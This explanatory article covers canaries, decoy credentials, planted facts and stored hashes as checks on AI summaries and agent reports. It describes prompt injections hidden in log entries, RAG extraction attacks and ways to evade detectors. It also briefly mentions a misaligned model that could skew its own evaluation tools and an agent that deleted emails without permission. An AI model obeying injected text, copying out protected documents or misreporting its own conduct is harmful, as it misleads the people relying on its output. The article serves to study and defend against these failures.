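# Canary strings, canary credentials and stored hashes as checks on summaries and other model-generated text

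## What can a planted phrase or a stored hash reveal about a summary?

Many people now read a language model's summary instead of the original document, or read the report that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) writes about its own work. Someone who sees only the summary or report cannot tell what the model left out, or whether anybody edited the text before it arrived. Three older techniques from computer security can help. The owner of a document can plant a canary in it, which is content with no other function whose appearance, disappearance or use shows the owner that something happened. The owner can also plant a canary credential, a decoy key, password or link that no legitimate task needs and that sends an alert when somebody uses it. Or the owner can store a hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a text and that changes if any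 character of the text changes. A digital signature also links the text to the holder of a private key.

### Three failures in one incident log

Suppose an online services company has a model condense a month's fault log of 200 entries into one page for the head of operations. The engineer who owns the log has planted ten of the entries. Each describes an invented outage on a machine that doesn't exist, and each is serious enough that its instructions ("list every outage of more than an hour") require the model to include it. The engineer keeps the list of ten private, checks the page against it, and removes the invented outages before the head of operations reads the page.

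Suppose that entry 137, a real outage in which a backup failed, is missing from the page. The model may have mentioned it, and somebody may have deleted the line afterwards. The model may instead have read the entry and left it out, which is an omission. Or the model may have followed an instruction hidden in another entry. Logs often contain text from outsiders, such as an error message that a customer's browser sends, and an outsider can use such a message to tell the model to report that all backups succeeded. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, meaning text inside the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction.

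The head of operations sees the same page in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. If someone edited the page, it needs a safer delivery method. If the summariser left something out, the fix is a better summariser or a longer page. If outsiders' text took control of the model, the fix is to keep such text away from the model or limit what the model can do when reading it.

Several parties could be behind each failure. The most common cause is a careless summariser, since every summariser drops some relevant items even without tampering. The share it drops is its ordinary omission rate. An outside attacker who can write into the log can cause a takeover, and through it an omission. An intermediary, such as a colleague who forwards the page or a program that reformats it, can edit the page or trim the log beforehand, so that the model faithfully summarises 199 entries.

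The last possible cause of the fault in entry 137 is the agent itself. If the agent caused the fault and also writes the report, it supplies the evidence about its own conduct. AI developers already have a version of this problem. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, in which it had found no evidence of coherent dangerous goals. But it acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it.

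The three kinds of check respond to the three failures as follows.

| Check | Text changed after the model wrote it | Omission | Source text took control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten planted entries | Detects it if the edit removes one of the ten | Detects it if the model drops one of the ten | Detects it if the takeover costs the page one of the ten |
| Canary credential in a log entry | No | No | Detects it if the injected order leads an agent to use the credential |
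| Hash of the page, stored as soon as the model finishes | Detects any edit | No | No |

Any of the three failures can cause a planted entry to go missing, so its absence alone doesn't identify which one occurred. If a planted outage is missing but the page still matches its stored hash, nobody edited the page after the engineer stored the hash, so the fault lies with the model, its instructions or the log it received. Hashing the log too, and checking that hash at the point where the model receives the log, would show whether all 200 entries arrived. The decoy credential is useful only where an agent has tools, because a model that can only write text cannot try a password.

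These checks don't guarantee that the engineer learns about the failed backup in entry 137. If the model drops that entry but keeps all ten invented outages, the planted entries raise no alarm. The hash also matches, because a match shows only that the page hasn't changed since it was hashed.

### Required and forbidden markers

The ten outages are required markers, canaries whose absence from the output signals a problem. A canary can also be a forbidden marker, which signals a problem if it appears. The engineer could make one by adding to a planted entry an instruction to end the page with the words "cobalt heron". Those words don't belong in a sound summary, so if they appear at the bottom of the page, the model has followed an instruction it found in the log.

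How the check fails depends on the kind of marker the engineer chooses. With a required marker, ordinary summarising can cause a false alarm. The model may merge two outages into one line, run out of space, or describe the invented machine in words that the engineer's search does not recognise. These false alarms happen without an adversary, at least as often as the model ordinarily omits entries. The check misses damage that affects real entries but leaves the planted ones intact.

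If a forbidden marker is a random string of 20 hexadecimal digits, it has about 10^24 possible values, and no model will produce the right one by luck. Two common English words give less protection against coincidence. Innocent copying is a likelier cause of false alarms. A model might correctly report that one entry contained a suspicious order to add the words "cobalt heron", and a crude text search would flag that summary. The check misses a takeover that doesn't put the marker in the summary, for example when the model ignores the engineer's planted order and follows the attacker's.

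A check for a required marker tends to raise too many alarms, because even honest summarisers leave things out. Checking for a forbidden marker instead misses many bad summaries, because most kinds of error don't put the marker in the text.

### Leaked memos, decoy records and overwritten memory

A canary trap identifies a leaker by giving each recipient a differently worded copy of a document. Tom Clancy coined the name in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, though intelligence agencies, including Britain's MI5, had long used the method under the name "barium meal test". In the novel, each summary paragraph of a secret paper has six versions, and each of the 96 numbered copies contains a different mixture of them. Four such paragraphs would allow 6^4 = 1,296 mixtures. The paragraphs are deliberately lurid to tempt reporters into quoting them word for word, because a paraphrase would remove the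 identifying wording. Summarisers routinely paraphrase, so while an odd turn of phrase is enough to mark a leaked memo, a canary for a summary has to be a fact that can survive rewording, such as an outage on a named machine.

In a recent Canadian case, invented names planted in a voter list identified the copy that had been passed on, but not the person who passed it on. Elections Alberta, which runs the province's elections, adds invented names to every copy of the voter list it hands out. In April 2026 a separatist group, the Centurion Project, had a searchable database of close to three million voters online. Global News reported that investigators matched the invented names in it to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had received in 2025. The agency's lawyer told the court that he did not know how the list had changed hands and that somebody could have picked it up from a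 desk.

The agency then also used the same names as forbidden markers. Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) announced that staff would check every incoming petition for the Republican Party's seeded names, because a name that belongs to nobody should not appear among genuine signatures. A match leads only to "further scrutiny", which is sensible because a real Albertan might share an invented name. The check can also miss copied names. If the list held ten invented names among 2.9 million and a cheat copied 100,000 names at random onto a petition, the chance of including at least one invented name would be 1 − (1 − 100,000/2,900,000)^10, or about 30 per cent.

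Decoy database records serve a different purpose: revealing that someone has accessed the data at all. In *Honeytokens and detection*, a post to an intrusion detection mailing list, Spitzner (2003) began with thefts of credit card and social security numbers that the victims had not noticed for weeks or months. He proposed inserting worthless numbers that no one should ever use, and watching for them. In *Honeytokens*, the Slashdot contributor martyros retold an example from a later Spitzner article, in which a hospital adds a record for a patient named "John F. Kennedy". No such patient exists, so the staff have no reason to open the record.

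Augusto (2003) pointed out in a reply on the mailing list that any program that reads a whole table will also read the decoy and set off the alarm. A summariser has to read all 200 entries, so it would set off the alarm every time. A decoy in a log is therefore useful only if the alert depends on someone using it, such as by trying to log in with a planted password.

The third ancestor, the stack canary, comes closest to a required marker. While a program runs a function, it keeps in memory the address to return to when the function ends. If the programmer forgot to limit the length of an input, an attacker can send one that overruns its reserved space and overwrites that address, making the program jump to code the attacker chose. In *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998) modified a compiler so that every function first places a "canary word" beside the return address and checks it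 before returning. If the word has changed, the program halts. All the attacks they studied stopped giving the attacker full control of the machine once they recompiled the vulnerable code with the modified compiler.

The program checks the canary word and, if it is unchanged, treats the return address as intact. Cowan and colleagues conceded that this inference does not hold in general, since a stray pointer can alter any word in memory. It holds for these attacks because the attacker can only write bytes in order and has to cross the canary to reach the address. They noted that an attacker might still find a rare flaw that lets the writing skip over the canary, or might guess its value and write it back in place. To guard against guessing, they chose the words at random each time the program started. The canary also stopped an attack on a program called SuperProbe, but this was partly luck,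 because the attack did not touch the return address and failed only because the extra word had shifted the layout of memory.

The analogy between stack canaries and planted entries is weakest here, because a summariser, or somebody who edits its page, can change or drop a real entry without touching a planted one. An intact stack canary is good evidence about one particular address, but the engineer has to use ten intact planted outages to estimate what happened to the other 190 entries. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted entries resemble the real ones.

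### The canary string in BIG-bench

In AI research, "canary string" usually means something else. The best-known example dates from 2022 and belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. Its creators worried that the tasks would end up in models' training data, so that a high score would reflect memory instead of skill. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that they meant every task file and every discussion of the benchmark to carry the same unique hexadecimal string, so that developers could find these documents and filter them out. Other benchmarks later added their own strings, many of which contained the original so that a filter for BIG-bench would catch them too.

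This string marks the source and does not check any output. It depends on whoever assembles the training data recognising it and choosing to act on it, so it works better the more people know it, whereas the engineer's ten planted outages lose their value once the summariser can recognise them.

Developers differ in whether they use canary strings to filter training data. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it drops documents containing the BIG-bench string or a similar one, and sometimes whole collections of associated documents. It also removes documents that match or closely resemble test questions. But rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, stayed in the training data along with solutions and model-written answers. On one of these questions, the model's working led to a sum of 60,671, but it then wrote down 237, the correct answer.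 Anthropic advised attaching canary strings to models' answers as well as to the tests. According to the LessWrong post, Google chooses not to filter on the strings. A commenter there with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models defended the choice, saying that Google's filters look for the benchmark questions themselves and so also catch copies that never carried a string.

The string can also be a sign that text meant to be kept out of training data got in, since a model that can recite it must have seen it somewhere. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models in which the string has shown up. The Claude Opus 4.5 case is puzzling, given Anthropic's stated filtering, and the post does not claim to explain it. Reciting the string does not prove that a model saw any test questions, because the model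 could have learned it from blog posts about AI evaluation.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of calculation and error-detection problems in medical physics, has both a canary string and stored hashes. Every item carries the string with a notice asking developers to keep the document out of training data. The makers also published a hash covering the numerical parameters of the 1,200 test items, and further hashes covering their wording and the grading program. Anyone who has the items and the software can recompute the hashes to check, without the makers' help, whether a question has changed since publication. The hashes can't show whether a developer trained on the items. For that, the makers rely on the string and on keeping the test items secret. A private key generates the items, so if they leak, the makers can use a new key to produce a new set.

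## How can planted facts show that a summary left something out?

The ten planted outages are a sample of the bad news in the log. If someone between the log and the head of operations drops a fifth of the outages, about a fifth of the planted ones should be missing too.

### Writing, placing and removing the plants

Suppose 30 of the log's 190 real entries describe outages of more than an hour. With the ten plants added, the page should list 40. The engineer models each plant on a real outage, with the same format, a machine name in the usual style, and a duration and cause that have occurred before. A plant about a server-room fire would be useless because no summariser would skip it, so finding it on the page is no evidence that the page also kept a ninety-minute disk failure. A trivial plant has the opposite fault, because honest summaries leave it out. If a third of the real outages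 involve backups, about a third of the plants should too.

Each plant should appear in the log only once, because repetition hides deletions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, traced 1,791 facts in clinical notes of medical consultations and found that 574 (32 per cent) appeared in more than one place in the same note. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Likewise, if the log mentions a plant twice, somebody can cut one mention and the log will still pass the check. However, plants mentioned only once are somewhat easier to lose than real outages that later entries refer back to.

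The engineer then picks positions at random, which in a dated log means random dates and times. Position can affect what a summary keeps. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction, which automatically replaces an agent's long working history with a summary. Most of the systems tested kept an instruction more often when it was near the end of the history. Ten facts planted at the end of the log might therefore survive while real outages in the middle are left out. Random positions can also bunch together by chance, so it is better to draw one at random within each block of 19 real entries.

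She keeps a clean copy of the log and gives the planted copy to the summariser with the usual instructions. Before reading the summary, she should decide which details of each plant have to survive, such as the date and rough duration. She then checks for the ten plants one at a time, reading the summary rather than just searching for machine names, because it may report an outage without naming the machine. If she invented an outage of "db-14" from 02:10 to 03:45 on the 9th, a statement that a database server was down for about an hour and a half early that day covers the plant, but a remark that several databases had problems does not.

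Whoever planted the invented outages has to remove them before anyone relies on the summary. Deleting their ten lines is not enough, because a summary also contains statements that depend on all the entries together. If it opens with "40 outages, a third more than last month", the count stays wrong after the lines are gone, and a search for the plants will not find the mistake. One solution is to tell the model to leave out totals and trends, then compute those separately from the clean log. Running the summariser again on the clean log would also remove the plants, but the new summary would be untested and may drop entries that the first one kept. For some documents, a leftover plant is too dangerous to risk using this method. For example, an invented drug allergy that stays in a patient's record could change the patient's treatment.

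### The chance of catching a selective editor

Suppose that a tamperer drops a fraction f of the adverse entries and cannot tell planted ones from real ones. Any single plant then survives with probability 1 − f. If the fate of each plant is independent of the others, all k plants survive with probability (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − f)^k. The tamperer escapes only if every plant survives, so the chance of catching him is

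1 − (1 − f)^k.

For f = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance that all ten planted facts survive is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so the engineer has an 89 per cent chance of catching him. The table gives this chance, in per cent, for other values of f and k.

| Share of adverse entries dropped | 10 plants | 20 plants | 50 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 33 | 64 |
| 5% | 40 | 64 | 92 |
| 10% | 65 | 88 | 99 |
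| 20% | 89 | 99 | over 99 |

If the tamperer drops a fraction f of the bad news, the engineer needs k = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) plants, or about 3/f, to catch him 95 times in 100. That is 14 plants if he drops a fifth of the bad news and 59 if he drops a twentieth. In a log with 30 real outages, 59 plants would outnumber the real ones by almost two to one, so the method is practical only against fairly heavy cutting.

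The formula does not apply to the loss of entry 137 alone, because the fraction f describes an editor who thins out bad news in general. An editor who removed one of the 40 outages at random would remove a planted one one time in four, but a person who removes entry 137 because it records his own mistake isn't choosing at random.

### When plants go missing together or stand out

Independence fails when entries disappear in groups. Suppose the company has five sites with equally many outages, and the tamperer removes everything from one of them, which is again a fifth of the bad news. If all ten plants concern the same site, they all vanish or all stay, so the chance of catching him falls from 89 per cent to 20 per cent, the same as with a single plant. If the engineer instead puts two plants at each site, she is certain to catch him, because removing any site removes two plants. It is therefore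 better to spread the plants over every grouping by which somebody might remove entries, such as sites, weeks and types of machine.

Recognisable plants weaken the check more. If the tamperer recognises each plant with probability q and leaves the recognised ones in place, a plant goes missing with probability f(1 − q) instead of f, and the chance of catching him becomes 1 − (1 − f(1 − q))^k. With f = 0.2 and ten plants, that chance drops to 65 per cent if he recognises half of them and to 18 per cent if he recognises nine in ten. If he recognises all ten, he can remove every real outage and the page will still pass. A model that detects the plants could do the same. The engineer's plants are easy to recognise for anybody with access to the company's equipment list, because each describes a machine that doesn't exist.

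The formula also leaves out ordinary omission, since it supposes that an honest page keeps every plant.

### Sentinels and fake database records

Computer scientists worked out this kind of sampling for a customer who stores a large file with an online archive and wants to check that the archive still has the whole file, without downloading it. A simple check uses a keyed hash, which depends on a secret key as well as on the file. The customer computes the hash before uploading the file, and later reveals the key and asks the archive to compute the same hash. This works, but the archive has to read the entire file for every check, and the customer has to store a separate hash for each check.

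*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski 2013, first published in 2007) describes a method that avoids both drawbacks. The customer encrypts the file and inserts check blocks with random values, called sentinels, at random positions. Encrypted data also looks random, so the archive cannot tell a sentinel from the rest of the file. To run a check, the customer asks for the values at some of the sentinels' positions. If the archive has corrupted 20 per cent of the file, each sentinel has about a one in five chance of revealing it (the f in the formula). The customer can ask for hundreds of sentinels, and with 100 the archive's chance of escaping detection is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion.

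Sentinels are poor at detecting small damage. If the archive corrupts three random bits, the sentinels, which typically make up about 2 per cent of the stored file, will almost certainly not reveal it. Juels and Kaliski instead relied on an error-correcting code, extra data from which the customer can reconstruct damaged parts, to repair small errors. A summary includes no such data, so the head of operations could not reconstruct entry 137 from it, and small losses go both undetected and unrepaired.

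Encryption guarantees that sentinels blend in, but a summariser has to read plain text, so the engineer's plants are only as well hidden as her writing makes them. A customer who asks for a sentinel also reveals where it is, which limits how many checks one file can support. The engineer needs ten new plants each month because she faces the same limit if the tamperer can compare the page before and after she removes the old ones.

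Also in 2007, Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrity Auditing of Outsourced Data*, used fake records to check whether a database had returned complete results. A company keeps its encrypted records with an outside provider and sends queries such as "all orders with a price between 30 and 80". A careless or dishonest provider might return only some of the matching records. The company mixes fake records into the data and keeps its own copy of the fakes. It runs each query on that copy too, and compares the number of fakes it finds with the number the provider returned.

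The company gives every record a check value so that it can tell the fakes from the real records. For a real record, the value is a hash of the contents, and for a fake it is that hash plus one. The company can decrypt the contents and recompute the hash, but the provider sees only encrypted contents, so it can't recognise or forge a fake. Xie and colleagues also described a version in which a mathematical function generates the fakes, so the company doesn't have to store them. They warned that the scheme fails if the provider can tell fake records from real ones.

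Their formula for the chance of escape follows the deletions instead of the fakes. With N real records and K fakes, someone who deletes one record at random avoids the fakes with probability N/(N + K). If that succeeds, the next deletion avoids them with probability (N − 1)/(N + K − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of never deleting a fake. This removes the assumption of independence, because each fraction accounts for the records already deleted. In the engineer's log, with 30 real outages, ten fakes and eight deletions, the product is 7.6 per cent, so she catches the tamperer 92 per cent of the time. The simpler formula gave 89 per cent for the same one-fifth cut.

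With enough fakes, the method catches even very small deletions. If a database holds a million real records and 100,000 fakes, an attacker who deletes 50 records has about a 0.9 per cent chance of escaping detection, although he has removed fewer than one record in 20,000. No log or report could carry that many invented entries. A database query with exact limits also has one right answer, so the company knows which fakes must come back, whereas a request for "a summary of the month" has no single right answer.

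### Estimating how many real entries are missing

Error seeding, a technique from software testing, can estimate how much is missing, while sentinels and fake records only signal that something is. A test manager inserts S known faults into a program and lets testers search it without telling them which faults are artificial. Suppose they find s of the seeded faults and n real ones. If seeded and real faults are equally hard to find, the testers have found about the same share of each, so n/N = s/S, where N is the unknown total number of real faults. This gives the estimate N = nS/s.

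Suppose the page lists eight of the ten invented outages and 24 real ones. The estimated number of real outages is 24 × 10/8 = 30, so the page is missing about six. This estimate is rough because there are only ten invented outages. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, which means that between about one and thirty real outages could be missing. The estimate of missing outages will also be too low if the invented outages stand out more than the real ones.

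If the log has a field for duration, the engineer doesn't need an estimate, because a short program can list every outage of more than an hour and compare that list with the summary. This would also show that entry 137 is missing. Planting facts is worth the effort when no program can reliably list the real items, as in interview transcripts, long email threads or an agent's free-text notes.

### What tests of language models have measured

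The best-known tests with planted text are needle-in-a-haystack tests. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks the model to find it. By 2024, several leading models had near-perfect scores. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model summarises, because the needle is usually a surprising sentence and the tester's question indicates what to look for. A summariser has to pick out the important information without such a hint.

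Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, came closer to the engineer's procedure. They used language models to write collections of about 100 documents on one topic, such as conversations between students preparing for an exam. The collections averaged 93,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and each contained about 62 specific facts, which the researchers called insights. Each insight appeared in at least five documents. A model then had to answer a question about one subtopic, such as managing stress, with a bulleted summary. For each insight, the summary scored 100 for full coverage, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for none.

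Models given the whole collection at once had average coverage scores from 44.5 (Cohere's Command-R+) to 76.2 (Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus). The researchers told the models how many points to write and repeated every insight, which is help the engineer's summariser would lack. These models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. Two people who did the same task with only the relevant documents to read scored 74.5, so careful human summaries can miss planted facts too.

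The grading results will stay useful for longer, because they test the step in which the engineer looks for each plant by meaning. When people independently graded the same summaries, their coverage scores had a correlation of 0.77. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.72 with the human scores, and grading 200 summaries cost about $7 with the model and $325 with human annotators. Laban and colleagues thus showed that a model can look for facts in a summary almost as consistently as a second person if it is given the list of facts.

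Models do much worse at finding what a summary left out when they have no list of planted facts to check. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easy version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both the original and the shortened text, and asked which lines were missing. A few lines of ordinary code can solve this without error. Across 4,302 cases, the best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, scored 71.2 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and lines wrongly reported as missing. No model scored above 40 per cent on code changes.

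The same kind of model is far better at spotting additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter data set instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86.2 per cent on code. The researchers suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which relates words in the input to one another, because a deleted line leaves nothing for it to relate to. Scores rose markedly when they put the words "missing line" wherever they had cut something, which supports their explanation but does not prove it. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single deleted outage may be harder to catch than several.

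The models tested in AbsenceBench date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes a variant in which a model must find three passages missing from a shuffled copy. Shuffling makes the task more like checking a real summary, which rarely keeps the order of its source.

In more recent medical experiments by Fox and colleagues, a model judge read the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note, and had to flag problems in the note. The researchers had removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, where guessing gives 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the judge's instructions or polling it eight times did not make it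 usable for detecting missing facts.

Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one separately. A pipeline built this way flagged 24.6 per cent of notes with an omission and 2.7 per cent of complete notes, while a single prompt that followed the same steps flagged 36.9 and 6.2 per cent. The results are modest, and both methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note, but they agree with the other tests. A model that struggles to answer "is anything missing?" has a better chance with "does the page mention a 95-minute database outage on the 9th?", and each planted fact can be checked with a specific question like that.

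Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, proposed a way to check whether a summary includes a real fact, without planting anything. They replace one fact in the source with alternatives of the same type, such as a different date, and leave the summary as it is. Then they measure how much the change alters the probability that a language model assigns to the summary's wording. Swapping the date should make the summary less likely if the summary contains the original date, and should make little difference if it doesn't. The measure still depends on how the summary phrases the fact, which Karkehabadi and colleagues name as the main unsolved problem.

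Wang and colleagues' work on compaction is the closest test of planted items in summaries. They wrote 15 standing instructions that a user might give an agent, inserted them one at a time into histories that were mostly 100,000 tokens long, and had various systems summarise the result. A model then judged whether each summary kept the instruction's meaning, whatever the wording. On average, only 17 per cent of the instructions survived. In a separate experiment, an agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted some without permission in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had left out that instruction.

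These were instructions, not facts, and 100,000 tokens is a long history. At 10,000 tokens, or about 200 log entries of 50 tokens each, the systems kept around 90 per cent of the instructions in one of the data sets. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measures how many questions about the original a reader could still answer from the compacted text. It describes exact numbers and exceptions to general rules as the content that compression discards first. Requiring the page to reproduce "95 minutes" is therefore a stricter test than accepting "over an hour".

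None of these studies planted facts to catch deliberate omission. Fu and colleagues and Fox and colleagues removed material on purpose, but only to test whether models would detect the gaps. The systems that Wang and colleagues tested lost instructions during ordinary summarising. The 89 per cent figure is calculated from assumptions, and no experiment has yet confirmed it for summaries.

### Making the test fair with a coverage rule

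A summary is supposed to leave things out, so a missing planted fact doesn't always indicate a fault. If the engineer asks for "the most important events of the month", the model may reasonably omit a planted ninety-minute outage of an obscure machine. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for checking summaries of hospital records, counts a sentence from the record as an omission only if it belongs in the summary and the summary fails to cover it. The method learns what belongs from clinicians' past summaries, ranks the record's sentences accordingly, and reports only the top-ranked sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

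Judgements of importance are unstable, so they are a poor basis for an alarm. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade how much the same clinical details mattered, the models agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written grading guide, kappa reached 0.66, but the two graders and the set of details had also changed, so the guide may not explain the whole increase.

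Under an explicit coverage rule, such as "list every failed login" or "list every outage of more than an hour", the model may not omit an entry for being too minor. The engineer then knows which plants must appear, much as the company knows which fake records its query must return. The plants should satisfy the rule by a clear margin. An outage of 95 minutes is a fair test, but one of 61 minutes could lead to a dispute over rounding. If the rule also requires one line per outage, the model may not merge a plant with a real entry, which would leave the engineer guessing whether the plant counted. The summary must also have room for everything the rule covers. A model that has to fit 40 outages into 20 lines will break one instruction or the other, and a missing plant then points to a fault in the instructions.

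A model may not follow even a clear rule. Wang and colleagues found that a prompt written to preserve users' instructions improved retention, but retention in long chats still stayed below 40 per cent. They got above 90 per cent by having a small model read the user's messages one by one, copy out any standing instructions, and attach the list to the summary. The engineer could similarly have a program or a small model copy every long outage into an appendix, entry by entry, while the main model writes the rest of the page.

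A coverage rule protects only the kind of entry it names. A page can list every outage of more than an hour, including all ten planted ones, and still leave out a series of ten-minute outages that together did more harm.

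## How can a secret phrase show that a model has stopped following its instructions?

Planted outages can show that something is missing from the page, but not why. One possible cause is an instruction hidden in the log that the model obeyed. A known-answer check looks for such an instruction before the summariser reads the log. The engineer gives a model the log and asks it to repeat a secret phrase. She knows the right output, so a simple program can grade it. If the model doesn't repeat the phrase, something in the log has probably overridden her instruction.

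### Repeating a secret next to untrusted text

The program that runs the check generates a random string, say K7Q2M9XD, and uses it only once. It writes an instruction to repeat this string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted text. It sends all of this to a detector, a model used only for this check, and searches the output for the string. If the output contains the string, the program treats the text as clean and passes it to the summariser. Otherwise, it treats the text as contaminated and holds it back.

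Suppose the untrusted text is entry 88 of the incident log, which records that a disk on db-03 responded slowly at 09:14 and recovered after a restart. The entry contains no instruction that conflicts with the engineer's, so the detector outputs K7Q2M9XD and the program accepts the entry. Now suppose entry 88 is instead an error message from a customer's browser, and the customer has inserted an instruction to report that all backups succeeded. A detector that obeys this instruction outputs "All backups succeeded this month". K7Q2M9XD is missing from that output, so the program flags the entry and the engineer can read it.

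The engineer's instruction requires the detector to include a secret string in its output, so a missing string is a sign that the detector may have stopped following the instruction. By contrast, the phrases that conference organisers hid in submitted papers appear in a model's output only when the model obeys the document. The secret string has to be new each time, because anyone who knew it in advance could write it into the log for the detector to copy. StackGuard likewise chose its canary words at random so that attackers could not know them in advance.

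A harmless log entry can fail this check. Operators' notes are full of commands, such as "restart the backup service", and the detector might respond to one of these instead of repeating the string. It is more dangerous when a malicious entry passes. This can happen if the detector resists the hidden order and returns the string, because the summariser may be a different model that obeys the order. The check measures only how the detector reacts, so the engineer has to assume that the summariser would react similarly.

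The check also runs before any summary exists, so it can't detect a line that somebody deletes from the finished page, or a real outage that the summariser leaves out for lack of space.

### A detector that is easy to hijack

A model that resists orders hidden in the text makes a poor detector, because it repeats the secret whether or not the text contains an attack. A good detector should be easier to hijack than the summariser. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes a detector trained to be more easily hijacked than an ordinary model. This does little harm, because the detector only repeats strings and has no tools. An attacker who hijacks it only stops it from repeating the secret, which raises the alarm.

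The training sets two sides against each other. The attacking side searches for injected text that the detector overlooks, so that it still repeats the secret, although the main model obeys the order. The defending side then adjusts the detector so that it loses the secret when it reads such text. The two sides take turns, and each uses gradients, which are calculations of how a small change to the text or the detector would alter the result. In simplified form, the problem is

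min over D of max over A of [miss(D, A) + false alarm(D)].

Here D is the detector and A is the injected text. The first term is high when the detector repeats the secret despite A, and the second is high when it fails to repeat the secret on clean text. Without the second term, the detector could score perfectly by never repeating anything. The attacking side also has to keep the main model under its control. Otherwise it could evade the detector with text that the main model ignores, which doesn't need to be detected.

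*DataSentinel* reports that its trained detector was effective against both existing attacks and attacks adapted to evade it, in tests on several data sets and models. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) later found a structural weakness in known-answer checks that brought the detection rate as low as 0 per cent.

### CanaryRAG's two runs

A company that lets customers question its private documents faces a different risk, that a dishonest user will extract them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds the passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The user can phrase questions so that the model copies out the passages, and with enough questions can rebuild much of the collection. Comparing each answer with the passages doesn't show whether this has happened, because a good answer also draws on them.

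Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed CanaryRAG for this problem in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*. (They are a different group from the Xie and colleagues who planted fake database records.) The system inserts short random strings into the retrieved passages, by default at the beginning of sentences, and then runs two models in parallel.

The run that answers the user must not output any of the strings. They are meaningless and unrelated to the question, so if one appears, the model is probably copying its source word for word. The parallel run gets the same question, plus an instruction to copy out the text it has been given. Its output must contain the strings, usually all or all but one. If too few appear, something in the question has interfered with the instruction to copy. The system blocks the answer if either run fails its check.

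The same random strings are therefore forbidden in one run and required in the other. The parallel run is in effect a known-answer check on the user's question. It needs only one of the retrieved passages, and a small model can do the copying.

The system also has to catch a canary string before the user sees it, even though the model produces its answer a few tokens at a time. A string may span several tokens, so checking each token alone would miss it. CanaryRAG collects the output in blocks whose maximum length is at least that of the longest string. It joins each new block to the previous one, searches the combined text, and releases the earlier block only if it finds no canary string.

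Suppose a string takes four tokens and each block holds six. If the string begins at the fifth token, two of its tokens fall in the first block and two in the second, so searching each block separately would miss it. Holding back the first block until both can be searched together catches the whole string before any of it reaches the user, but delays the output slightly.

Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on 500 passages sampled from each of three collections: medical conversations, encyclopaedia passages and biomedical texts. Two automated attacks each made up to 1,500 attempts. On the medical conversations, the stronger attack recovered 97.4 per cent of the passages without a defence and 1.6 per cent with CanaryRAG. Averaged over all the collections and attacks, recovery fell to 4 per cent of its undefended level. The researchers did not block users after the system caught them, so a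 real attacker would probably recover less.

The two runs together detected 99.2 per cent of ordinary extraction attempts. The run that answers the user detected 98.2 per cent on its own, so the parallel run added little. It added much more when the attacker knew about the strings and tried to avoid showing them. Against two such attacks, the answering run alone detected 51.8 and 23.4 per cent of attempts, while both runs together detected 94.1 and 95.6 per cent. Placement mattered less, as putting the strings only between passages lowered detection of an informed attacker from 94.1 to 88.4 per cent.

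At most 0.15 per cent of ordinary questions caused a false alarm, and adding the strings barely changed a standard measure of answer quality (from 0.517 to 0.515 on the medical conversations). The researchers suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. If each question has a 0.15 per cent chance of a false alarm and the system blocks a user after three alarms in 100 questions, it will wrongly block about one in 2,000 users who ask 100 ordinary questions. This assumes that false alarms are independent, so the risk is higher for a user whose ordinary questions tend to confuse the copying run.

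CanaryRAG detects the extraction of documents but not an altered or incomplete summary. A summary that leaves out entry 137 contains none of the random strings, and the copying run is unaffected. Xie and colleagues argue that summaries are of little use to the attacker they consider, who wants the original wording.

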